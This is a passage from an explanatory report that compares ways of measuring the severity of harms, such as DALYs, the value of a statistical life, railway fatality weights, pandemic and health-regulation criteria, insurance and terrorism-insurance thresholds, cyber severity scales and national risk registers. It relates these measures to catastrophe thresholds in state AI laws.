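The Korean and global weights are fairly close for severe conditions but far apart for mild ones. The Korean weight is about 1.3 times the global one for severe depression and 3.8 times for mild depression. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, followed the global method closely, but 55 of its 226 weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights also differed from the global ones. An assessor can therefore put some trust in a total that consists mostly of deaths and severe illness, but should recalculate with different weights if the total is mostly mild cases.

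### Sixty deaths against 20,000 cases of depression

Suppose one incident kills 60 people aged 40 who would each have lived another 45 years. Another causes severe depression in 20,000 people, all of whom recover after a year.

| Measure | 60 deaths | 20,000 cases of depression | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 60 | 0 | The deaths |
| Casualties, if depression is not a serious injury | 60 | 0 | The deaths |
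| Casualties, if it is | 60 | 20,000 | The depression, by 333 times |
| DALYs | 60 × 45 = 2,700 | 20,000 × 0.658 × 1 = 13,160 | The depression, by 4.9 times |

A count of deaths leaves out the depression, and a count of casualties either leaves it out too or counts each case the same as a death. DALYs give an answer in between, which does not depend much on the exact disability weight. The uncertainty interval for severe depression runs from 0.477 to 0.807, which puts the total between 9,540 and 16,140 DALYs. The weight would have to fall below 0.135 for the deaths to be worse. Duration matters more, since the two incidents would be about equal if the depression lasted ten or eleven weeks.

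The same arithmetic shows a problem with the reference level in the three state laws. If 51 people die at 40, they lose 2,295 DALYs. But 51 serious injuries also exceed the threshold, and if each has a weight of 0.2 and heals in six months, they total only 5.1 DALYs. Eight people with severe depression for a year lose slightly more than that, and legislators would not call their illness a catastrophe. The drafters chose a threshold that officials could apply by counting people, and it does not convert sensibly into DALYs at the lower end.

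An assessor under an open clause can deal with this by reporting both figures. A harm above 2,295 DALYs is at least as bad as 51 deaths in middle age, so judging it comparably severe doesn't depend on the generous treatment of injuries. A harm that exceeds only the lower figure needs a further argument to support that judgment.

### Age, disability and what the total omits

A common objection is that DALYs undervalue the old. If the 60 victims were 80 and each had ten years left to live, their deaths would come to 600 DALYs instead of 2,700. A gas attack on a nursing home would then seem less than a quarter as severe as the same attack on an office.

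Earlier editions of the Global Burden of Disease study gave extra weight to years at certain ages and discounted future years, but the current method does neither (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). Discounting at 3% a year would cut the 45 lost years to about 25. Even without these adjustments, an older person's death adds less to the DALY total, because everyone's year counts the same and older people have fewer left. That is reasonable for planning a vaccination programme but less suitable for a safety threshold, since the state laws count people and make no distinction by age. An assessor should therefore give the number of deaths beside the DALY total.

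Another objection is that DALYs treat disabled people's lives as worth less. This is partly a confusion with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts years lived and scales each one by the quality of the person's health. Under the standard QALY method, saving a disabled person produces fewer QALYs than saving a healthy person of the same age. DALY calculations base the years lost to a death on age and life expectancy, and don't deduct anything for a disability the person already had. But Turner and colleagues note that analysts sometimes use local life expectancy, which would make a death in a poor country count for less. Using a standard life table for every country avoids this problem.

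The objection is stronger against the disability weights. Survey respondents judge which of two people is healthier, often without having lived with either condition. Defenders reply that a weight measures lost health, not the worth of a life, and the survey question does ask only about health. But this also means that a weight cannot capture everything that makes a condition bad to live with, such as poverty or stigma.

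DALYs also omit grief unless it becomes an illness. In the deepfake extortion case, suppose the 30 people who died were 25 and had 60 years left, and 10,000 of the survivors had six months of moderate depression. The deaths come to 1,800 DALYs, and the depression, which the casualty count missed, adds 1,980, for a total of 3,780. That total still excludes the parents' bereavement, the humiliation of victims who never became ill, closed schools and the loss of trust in the police. DALYs were only meant to measure health, so the assessor has to record these other losses on separate lines of the profile.

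Sixty deaths in one theatre give the same total as sixty scattered across a country. This is reasonable because each victim loses as much either way. If the theatre disaster overwhelms the local hospital and other patients die, those deaths belong in the profile as knock-on effects and raise the total. Any further difference comes from the public's stronger reaction to a single large disaster, which is a separate consideration.

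### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life converts deaths into money. Economists estimate it from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $142 a year for a job that raises their annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they receive $14.2 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million.

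That is also the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026 for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) cites job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which people already weigh such risks.

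At $14.2 million each, 51 deaths come to about $724 million. It would take 71 deaths to exceed the state laws' $1 billion damage threshold, so that threshold is somewhat harder to reach than their casualty threshold. The official figure is most useful for mixed harms, such as the earlier example of 49 deaths and $999 million of damage. That total is about $1.7 billion, still well above the reference level.

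The name misleads many people. The $14.2 million figure reflects how a large group values small risks, not what one person would accept in return for certain death. Regulators use it for rules that slightly reduce the risk for millions of people, such as a requirement for better brakes. Applying it to a disaster that has already killed thousands goes beyond the evidence, because surviving families and communities may lose things that nobody considered when choosing a job. The figure is safer to use as a rough exchange rate than as a full measure of the loss.

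US regulators have also argued over whether the value should depend on age. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. With a single value, a death at 80 counts as much as a death at 40, whereas in DALYs the death at 40 counts 4.5 times as much under the assumptions above.

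Two established methods can therefore rank the same incidents in opposite orders. Sixty deaths at age 80 come to $852 million and 600 DALYs, while twenty deaths at age 40 come to $284 million and 900 DALYs. More data would not settle which incident is worse, because the disagreement is over whether to count lives or years.

### Fatality equivalents on British railways

Railway managers need a simpler measure, because they have to total thousands of accidents a year, most of them minor. RSSB, the safety and standards body for Britain's railways, converts injuries into fatality equivalents. It treats each of these as equal to one death:

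- 8 "specified" injuries to staff on duty, such as amputations and most broken bones;
- 40 injuries for which a passenger or other member of the public goes from the scene to hospital;
- 100 injuries, or 100 cases of shock or trauma, that keep a member of staff off normal duties for more than seven days;
- 1,000 lesser injuries, or 1,000 other cases of shock or trauma.

Companies use the totals to compare risks and to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. An older version of the weights equated ten major injuries with one death. The weights changed in January 2021, and RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) attributes this mainly to new legal categories for reporting injuries. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* still gives a serious injury a tenth of the weight of a death.

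For serious injuries, the British weight for staff and the EU weight are close, and both are far below the one-to-one rate in the state laws. The 30 deaths and 90 serious injuries in the extortion case equal 39 fatality equivalents at the EU rate and about 41 at the British rate for staff. Both totals are below 51 deaths but well above 51 serious injuries, which equal only five or six fatality equivalents.

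The weights British railways give injuries depend on reporting categories as well as severity. A track worker who loses a leg counts as an eighth of a death, while a passenger with the same injury counts as a fortieth because the injury is recorded in the hospital category. The lower weight is probably reasonable on average, since many passengers go to hospital with minor injuries, but it would badly understate the harm from an attack that maimed passengers.

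Psychological harm produces an even larger gap. Under RSSB's categories, the 20,000 people with a year of severe depression would count as 200 deaths if they were staff who missed work and 20 if they were passengers. The same illness would therefore count as worse than the 60 deaths in the first case and less bad in the second. RSSB designed the passenger weight to include brief shocks, such as from witnessing an accident, so it is a poor guide to a year of severe illness.

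An assessor who borrows these weights should check which injuries they were meant for, especially when a small weight applies to a very large number of people. If 50,000 extortion victims each count as one-thousandth of a death, they add 50 fatality equivalents, more than the deaths and serious injuries together. If each counts as one ten-thousandth, they add five. Whether to add up small harms at all is a further ethical question.

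### Grading pandemics on two axes

Converting all harms into one unit is not always necessary. Early in a pandemic, officials need to decide what to do before they can estimate a death toll. The *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)*, from the US public health agency, the CDC, grades a new influenza virus from 1 to 5 for transmissibility (how easily it spreads) and from 1 to 7 for clinical severity (how ill it makes the people who catch it).

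Officials score several indicators for each axis, transmissibility and clinical severity. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (2013) applies the method to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. About 20% of people in a community developed symptoms, and each case infected 1.4 others on average. Each of these figures scores 3 for transmissibility. About 0.02% of people with symptoms died, which scores 2 for clinical severity. Overall, the pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. The 1918 pandemic was very high on both axes.

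A single death toll does not show how widely a virus spreads or how deadly it is. In a population of 330 million, a 20% attack rate and a 0.02% fatality rate give 13,200 deaths. A virus that infected a tenth as many people but was ten times as deadly would kill the same number. Officials would respond differently to the second virus because hospitals would have far fewer patients to treat and contact tracing might be more practical. Measuring spread and severity on separate axes preserves this difference. The axes correspond roughly to the scope and scale of a human rights impact under the UN's guiding principles, and an assessor could use them to distinguish a harm that slightly affects millions of people from one that ruins a few hundred lives.

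The scores are ranks, however, so multiplying them would be a mistake. A move from 2 to 3 on one axis may not add as much harm as a move from 3 to 4. The framework also has no rule for deciding whether a virus that scores 5 and 2 is worse than one that scores 2 and 5, so someone who needs a yes or no must still combine the axes.

Developers could more easily adopt CDC's two-stage assessment. CDC makes an initial assessment when information is scarce, and may give a range such as low to moderate transmissibility. When better data arrive, it makes a refined assessment, including separate results for different age groups. A developer with little evidence about an unlisted harm could likewise record a provisional range and say what evidence would narrow it.

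### Four questions for an unlisted disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a problem very similar to that of an open safety rule. Its International Health Regulations once required countries to report only three diseases, and this closed list left out anything new. *Global Public Health Security* describes how the 2005 version replaced the list with a procedure that could cover any public health emergency of international concern.

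Annex 2 of the regulations now sorts events in three ways. A country must report even one case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. Cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases always require an assessment, and so does any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. The assessment consists of four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
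2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four main questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials answer these with the help of eleven narrower questions, without weighting the answers or calculating a total score. A yes to any narrower question means yes to the main question it belongs to. For instance, the public health impact is serious if the number of cases or deaths is large for the time and place, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.

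The procedure does not measure severity, though. An odd but mild illness that draws inquiries from the international media could get a yes to the second and fourth questions, while a deadly outbreak of a familiar local disease might get a yes only to the first. These results are tolerable because notification only alerts WHO, and a false alarm does little harm. An AI developer could use a similar set of questions to decide which unlisted harms deserve a full comparison, but would need a stricter test to decide that one is comparable to a chemical attack.

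Simple questions also leave room for disagreement. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who report could improve results. The contributing characteristics in the EU Code of Practice resemble Annex 2's questions, but they leave even more room for disagreement because the Code doesn't set how many are enough.

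Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, although eleven countries, including the United States, rejected them. The four questions and the rule of two remain. A marked-up text from the Council of the EU shows that Annex 2 changed only in its description of events that need assessment, which now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

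The larger change is a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", defined in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The disease must be communicable and already count as an international emergency. It must also be spreading widely within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Finally, it must require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. Social disruption, which DALYs omit, is therefore a separate condition. The regulations don't define "substantial", so WHO's Director-General, who declares the emergency, must judge how much disruption is enough.

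## Measuring economic and infrastructure loss: insurance

Large insurance payments depend on whether an event counts as a catastrophe, so insurers rely on a sum of money and a rule for which losses belong to the same event, and try to avoid words like "substantial". An assessor needs both the sum and the rule when an unlisted harm is mainly economic, such as a cyberattack that halts production but injures nobody.

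### Loss floors and the definition of an event

American insurers mostly use Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that has estimated industry-wide losses since 1949. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, PCS gives an event a catastrophe number if it expects more than $25 million of insured damage and a significant number of affected policyholders and insurers. A fire that destroys a single $400 million factory would probably not get a number, because it would affect too few policyholders and insurers.

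PCS's floor is C$25 million in Canada but $2 billion in Japan, so PCS assigns no number to a typhoon that costs Japanese insurers $1.5 billion, although the loss is sixty times the American floor. PCS started covering Japan only in 2019, with a simpler method that requires less from local insurers, so the floor there reflects the service PCS offers more than the severity of Japanese typhoons.

Each country's loss threshold also applies separately when a storm crosses from the United States into Canada. A storm that did $24 million of insured damage in the United States and C$24 million in Canada would not count as a catastrophe in either country.

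After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, which had about $3.5 billion of insurance cover per "occurrence", argued that the two plane strikes were separate occurrences. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence under the wording that bound most of the insurers, and another jury found two under the wording that bound the rest. A developer could similarly dispute what counts as a "single incident", a term California leaves undefined.

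Loss estimates also take time to settle. PCS surveys insurers, scales up their reports to the whole market, and repeats the survey for large events until two rounds in a row give the same total. That took four months for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina. An assessor who compares a new harm's first estimate with an old disaster's final one may therefore understate the new harm.

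### Return periods and probable maximum loss

To estimate losses from events that have not happened, insurers use a computer model to simulate thousands of possible years, then rank the years by loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the hundredth-largest loss has a return period of 100 years, which means there is a 1% chance of losing at least that much in any one year. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

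An insurer's probable maximum loss is the loss at whatever return period it chooses to prepare for. The figures below cover the cyber policies of 61 insurers and come from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), which modelled ransomware that spreads by itself through a common operating system.

| Return period | Chance of at least this loss in a year | Insured loss |
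|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | None |
| 50 years | 2% | None |
| 100 years | 1% | $3.29 billion |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | $49.21 billion |

For the same kind of attack, the probable maximum loss is fifteen times as large at a 1,000-year return period as at a 100-year one, so readers can learn very little from a figure quoted without its return period.

The model's average annual loss of $238.9 million is below the $1 billion in the state AI laws, but it measures risk rather than severity because it includes the years with no attack. An assessor comparing severity needs the average loss in the years that had losses. Since the 50-year loss is zero, at most 2% of the simulated years had any loss, so the average in those years was at least $238.9 million ÷ 0.02, or about $12 billion. A few extreme years probably dominate that figure, as they usually do when losses are heavy-tailed.

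### The terrorism insurance trigger

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 contains a legal severity threshold that has been in force for more than two decades. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, many stopped covering terrorism. The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism coverage and commits the government to sharing very large losses.

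The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* provides federal compensation for insured losses only after the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, having consulted the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, must cause damage in the United States (with exceptions for some ships, aircraft and diplomatic premises), and must be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. Property and casualty insurance losses must exceed $5 million. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it.

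The government pays for certified acts only after their insured losses pass $200 million in the calendar year. Each insurer must also bear a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would bear the first $200 million, and the government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million. Once the year's losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays anything more.

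Treasury counts losses differently at the two lower thresholds. It includes amounts that policyholders would have to pay themselves because of a deductible or exclusion when applying the $5 million floor, because that test concerns the size of the event. It counts only what insurers owe when applying the $200 million trigger. Drafters of an AI rule with a dollar threshold need to make the same choice, because "$1 billion in damage" could be read either way if much of the damage is uninsured.

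No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported this (GAO, 2020), and *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that it was still true in September 2026. Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260. Payments by health and life insurers do not count towards the $5 million minimum, so a bomb that maims many people in a street can fall short of it, while a warehouse fire would exceed it. Because no act has been certified, nobody knows how a Secretary would treat a borderline case.

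The program expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate did the same in September, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text. The House bill would raise the certification floor to $10 million starting in 2029, according to a committee report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2002, so most of that increase would only offset inflation.

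### Pricing AI disasters in advance

In its annual "data call", Treasury also makes insurers estimate what they would owe under their current policies after a hypothetical attack. It describes the attack in detail, including the numbers of deaths and injuries. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The insurers' estimates total about $14.6 billion. About $12.9 billion of that is cyber losses, roughly eight times the losses from property damage and injured workers.

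*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government do the same for AI. It points out that insurers normally work from past claims, and AI catastrophes have produced hardly any. War games generate scenarios but rarely include systematic estimates of what they would cost. Insurers have the actuaries to make those estimates, and a legal duty brings in far more insurers than a voluntary exercise would. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in the 2017 data call, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

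An earlier theoretical paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), argues that the main obstacle is listing possible disasters, since analysts cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of. It proposes writing and refining scenarios systematically, then estimating the losses.

An AI catastrophe might be global and set off further catastrophes, which would make it much harder to price than a plane crash. Carpenter and colleagues accept this but reply that the damage would often be of a familiar kind. That is a good reply about severity, because a given pathogen kills the same number of people whether or not an AI model helped design it.

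They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. This is less convincing, because insurers in a data call take the scenario as given and estimate the loss from a far-fetched disaster as carefully as the loss from a likely one. That helps when comparing severity, since the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's view of likelihood.

The method's main weakness is its treatment of deaths. Treasury tells insurers how many deaths to assume, and they price those deaths mainly through workers' compensation, so the total includes employees but may leave out passers-by. An AI version of the method would need to report the death toll alongside the dollar figure.

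### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

Britain has a public severity scale for cyberattacks, modelled on the categories for hurricanes. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that began operating in February 2025, rates events from 1 to 5. The Independent reported that the centre considers only events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess. A technical committee led by Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, aims to publish a rating within 30 days.

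Two quantities set the category:

- the affected population, which is the number of organisations that lose £1,000 or more in their UK operations;
- the financial impact, which is the total loss to those organisations, including interrupted business, restored data, incident response and extortion payments.

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) places an attack in Category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs more than £5 billion, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Its grid has two axes, like the CDC's for pandemics, but the Centre combines them into one number.

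The first public rating covered the ransomware attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in April 2025. The Centre treated them as one event, partly because one group claimed responsibility for both. It put the loss at £270 million to £440 million and rated the event Category 2, according to National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event*.

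Later that year, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its assembly lines. The Centre rated the attack Category 3 and estimated a loss of £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. A 2026 Computer Weekly article on the Centre's plans for a US counterpart named these as the two major events of 2025.

At about $1.33 to the pound, the Jaguar Land Rover loss was about $2.5 billion, well above the $1 billion threshold in the state AI laws, while the retail attacks came to less than $600 million. The comparison is only approximate because the statutes cover damage to or loss of property, and most of the carmaker's loss came from lost production at the company and its suppliers. A court might not treat lost production as lost property, but an assessor could reasonably count it under an open clause.

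The scale works best in the middle. Category 5 has no upper limit, so a £6 billion attack and a £600 billion attack would get the same rating if both affected enough organisations. An assessor comparing harms near the top would have to use the loss estimates instead.

The scale also measures harm to organisations, not individuals, because its financial impact excludes effects on individuals. In a 2024 trial, the Centre found that some of the most talked-about attacks were not the costliest for the British economy. Computer Weekly gives the example of the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of around 64 million people. The theft of a whole country's medical records could therefore receive a low category, or none, even though nobody had judged the loss of privacy to be minor.

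Payouts may soon depend on these ratings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that insurers could exclude Category 5 events from their policies, or that a government backstop could use the scale as its trigger. Victims and insurers would then stand to gain or lose millions of pounds depending on whether an attack was rated 4 or 5, and the Centre could expect new challenges to its estimates.

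### A blackout in numbers

To measure the loss of an essential service, an assessor can start with how many people lose it, for how long, and what the lost supply was worth to them. For electricity, economists call this worth the value of lost load. They estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by calculating how much output businesses lose during one.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off 5 million people for 48 hours, and each person's share of demand, including shops and factories, is 1.5 kilowatts.

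1. **Time without service:** 5 million people × 48 hours = 240 million person-hours
2. **Lost supply:** 240 million person-hours × 1.5 kilowatts = 360,000 megawatt-hours
3. **Value at $10,000 per megawatt-hour:** $3.6 billion

The first two steps are simple, but the price in the third is very uncertain. London Economics' *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (2013) gives about £17,000 per megawatt-hour for households and small firms on a winter working day. The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) gives more than $35,000 for Texas.

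| Value per megawatt-hour | Loss after 48 hours | Time until the loss reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.8 billion | 27 hours |
| $10,000 | $3.6 billion | 13 hours |
| $35,000 | $12.6 billion | 4 hours |

All three prices put the two-day blackout above $1 billion. If it had lasted eight hours, only the highest price would have done so.

The likely deaths need a separate estimate. In *Lights Out* (2012), Anderson and Bell compared deaths in New York City during the blackout of August 2003 with the usual number for the time of year and found about 90 extra, most of them from disease rather than accidents. The city had about 8 million people, so the rate was about 11 per million, which would mean about 56 deaths among 5 million people. New York's outage lasted about a day, so if deaths rise in proportion to time, the 48-hour blackout would kill about 110.

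Either figure exceeds the 50 casualties in the state laws, even without counting injuries. Valued at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million each, the deaths add between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion to the loss. The range would be higher in severe cold. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, when blackouts left millions of people without heating.

This arithmetic becomes unreliable for long outages. A thirty-day outage at the same price would cost $54 billion, but the surveys mostly cover outages of a few hours or days. After a week, backup generators may run out of fuel, water pumps may stop and people may leave the area. The value of a lost megawatt-hour and the daily death rate would both change, so the assessor should estimate the harm from a month-long blackout separately instead of multiplying the one-day estimate by thirty.

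### What insured losses leave out

Insured losses can be a tiny fraction of the total damage. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack hit about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion of economic loss, of which insurers covered about $60 million, or 1.5%. The PCS figures exclude uninsured property, publicly owned property and utilities. In the blackout above, they would include spoiled stock in an insured supermarket but not a wrecked public substation.

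The gap is widest in poor countries, where few people have insurance and buildings cost less to replace. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed well over 100,000 people, and industry estimates of the insured loss were at most a few hundred million dollars. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people and cost insurers more than $10 billion. Ranking the two by insured loss would wrongly make Christchurch the more severe disaster. Using total economic loss would narrow the gap but not remove the problem, since a poor family's home and a poor worker's lost wages still have a low dollar value. The value of lost load has the same bias, because poorer customers can pay less to avoid an outage. Person-hours without service don't have this bias, which is a good reason to keep them in the consequence profile.

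Lost trust rarely leads to an insurance claim. If patients stop telling doctors the truth after a theft of medical records, their health may suffer for years, but no insurance policy covers that harm.

Money totals can also be too high, because one party's loss may be another's gain. When Marks & Spencer could not take online orders, some of its customers presumably shopped elsewhere, so the British economy lost less than the company did. If a model steals $1.1 billion, the thief gains what the victims lose, and a strict economic accounting would record only the side effects, such as the cost of the investigation and new security. But most people would not subtract the thief's gain from the victims' loss, and the state AI laws do not appear to do so either.

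Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports that the Centre counts extortion payments and transferred funds but leaves out fines, liability costs and apology payments, partly because these often only move a cost from one party to another. This makes sense for a national scale, since a ransom usually leaves the country while a fine stays in it. For a safety threshold, it seems better to count the victims' full loss and subtract any evidenced gains to innocent parties, such as rival shops, but not the thief's gain.

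## Comparing unlike harms in one table: disaster risk registers and AI severity tables

Governments also compare disasters that insurers cannot fully price. An agency that plans for floods, pandemics and cyberattacks needs to know which would do the most harm, even though floods mainly wreck homes, pandemics kill and cyberattacks interrupt services. Many agencies use a severity table, a grid that defines levels of severity for several kinds of harm side by side. Each cell holds an anchor, the example or number that defines one level for one kind of harm. If level 4 means 500 deaths in one column and £5 billion of damage in another, both count as equally severe.

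### The levels in the UK register

The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) covers 89 risks, from rail accidents to nuclear ones. It is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score it from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, casualties and evacuations;
- behaviour, including public outrage;
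- essential services, such as healthcare, energy, water and banking;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts;
- international relations and international law.

The register gives sample anchors for three kinds of harm. The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
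| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

In the UK's National Risk Register, a pandemic scores 5 overall, river flooding 4 and cyberattacks on infrastructure 3. A new edition came out in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives figures for a "moderate" cyberattack that match the 2025 bands.

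The reference level in the US state AI laws falls mostly in level 3 of the British scale, which covers both 51 deaths and $1 billion of damage (about £750 million). Fifty-one serious injuries reach only level 2. The state laws therefore define some events as "catastrophic" that a British national planner would call moderate or limited.

An assessor cannot infer a harm's level just from seeing it on a list. The 2025 register scores chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks at 2, 3 or 5, depending on their scale. Someone who asks whether an unlisted harm is "as bad as a chemical attack" could be asking about any of these levels.

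The wording of an anchor can matter as much as its number. The register counts mental health effects as casualties, which greatly affects the deepfake extortion case. The 30 deaths score 2, and the $150 million (about £113 million) in payments scores 3. Casualties also score 3 if only the 90 serious injuries count, but they score 5, the highest level, if the 10,000 survivors with six months of depression count too.

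Another British table has the same money bands but different death bands. The UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* in June 2026 to give a more detailed view of health risks. Where a risk also appears in the national register, the agency uses the same scenario. Dividing the lowest cost in each level by the lowest number of deaths gives each table's implied exchange rate between money and deaths.

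| Level | Cost from | Deaths from, national register | Implied rate per death | Deaths from, UKHSA | Implied rate per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £10 million | 9 | £1.1 million | 41 | £0.24 million |
| 3 | £100 million | 41 | £2.4 million | 201 | £0.5 million |
| 4 | £1 billion | 201 | £5 million | 1,001 | £1 million |
| 5 | £10 billion | 1,001 | £10 million | 5,001 | £2 million |

In both tables, the amount of money treated as equal to one death rises eight- or ninefold between levels 2 and 5, because the minimum cost rises tenfold with each level and the minimum number of deaths only about fivefold. It is hard to see why a death in a catastrophe should be worth nine times as much money as a death in a small accident, so the drafters probably just chose round numbers, as the drafters of the state laws perhaps did.

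At every level, UKHSA's table also equates a death with about a fifth as much money as the national table does. UKHSA attributes the different thresholds to its focus on health. Perhaps it needed higher bands to distinguish between diseases that each kill thousands. That would be a sensible reason for a health planner, but it has nothing to do with how bad a death is compared with a financial loss.

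### Dutch weights and Swiss prices

The Netherlands scores each kind of harm and then weights the scores. The *National Risk Assessment* (2019), from the Dutch counterterrorism and security coordinator (NCTV), assesses threats by their effect on six national interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The scoring guide, RIVM's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), divides each impact criterion into five classes, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic).

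A class C for deaths and a class D for economic damage can be combined only after someone decides how much each criterion matters. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010), who described the original Dutch method, call their approach to weighting "pluralistic". Analysts use several sets of weights, which represent different views of what matters, and check how far the results depend on them. An assessor can do the same with an unlisted harm. If it comes out above the reference level under every reasonable set of weights, the assessor doesn't have to decide which set is right.

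The Swiss method puts a price on each kind of damage. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) estimates each scenario's damage in natural units, such as the number of deaths, and multiplies each amount by a "marginal cost", the price of one more unit of that harm. It then adds up the results and charts the total in billions of francs. According to FOCP's *National risk analysis DES*, around 270 experts took part in the 2025 edition, and the damage estimates came from an expert survey. FOCP's *Risk matrix and hazard files* lists 44 hazards.

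A total in francs can show that one disaster is three times as bad as another, which levels cannot do. But somebody has to set a price for every kind of harm, including those that nobody buys or sells, and a new price can change a disaster's total and ranking even if the harm stays the same. The office adjusted these prices, called marginal costs, for the 2020 edition, according to FOCP's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*.

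### Two invented attacks under each method

Suppose a gas attack kills 900 people and does £50 million of damage, while an attack on a regional power grid kills 50 people and costs £2 billion. For simplicity, the comparison below uses only deaths and economic cost. It converts deaths to money following the Swiss approach, but uses the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, or about £10.7 million.

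| Method | Gas attack | Grid attack | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in the UK register (deaths, cost) | 4 and 2 | 3 and 4 | Unclear |
| Average of those levels | 3 | 3.5 | Grid attack |
| Highest of those levels | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| Average of UKHSA's levels | 2.5 | 3 | Grid attack |
| Conversion to money | £9.7 billion | £2.5 billion | Gas attack, by 3.8 times |

Every row uses the same facts, so the disagreement comes entirely from the methods. When deaths are converted to money, the gas attack is worse if each death is valued at more than about £2.3 million. Few official values in rich countries are that low, yet both averages rank the grid attack as worse.

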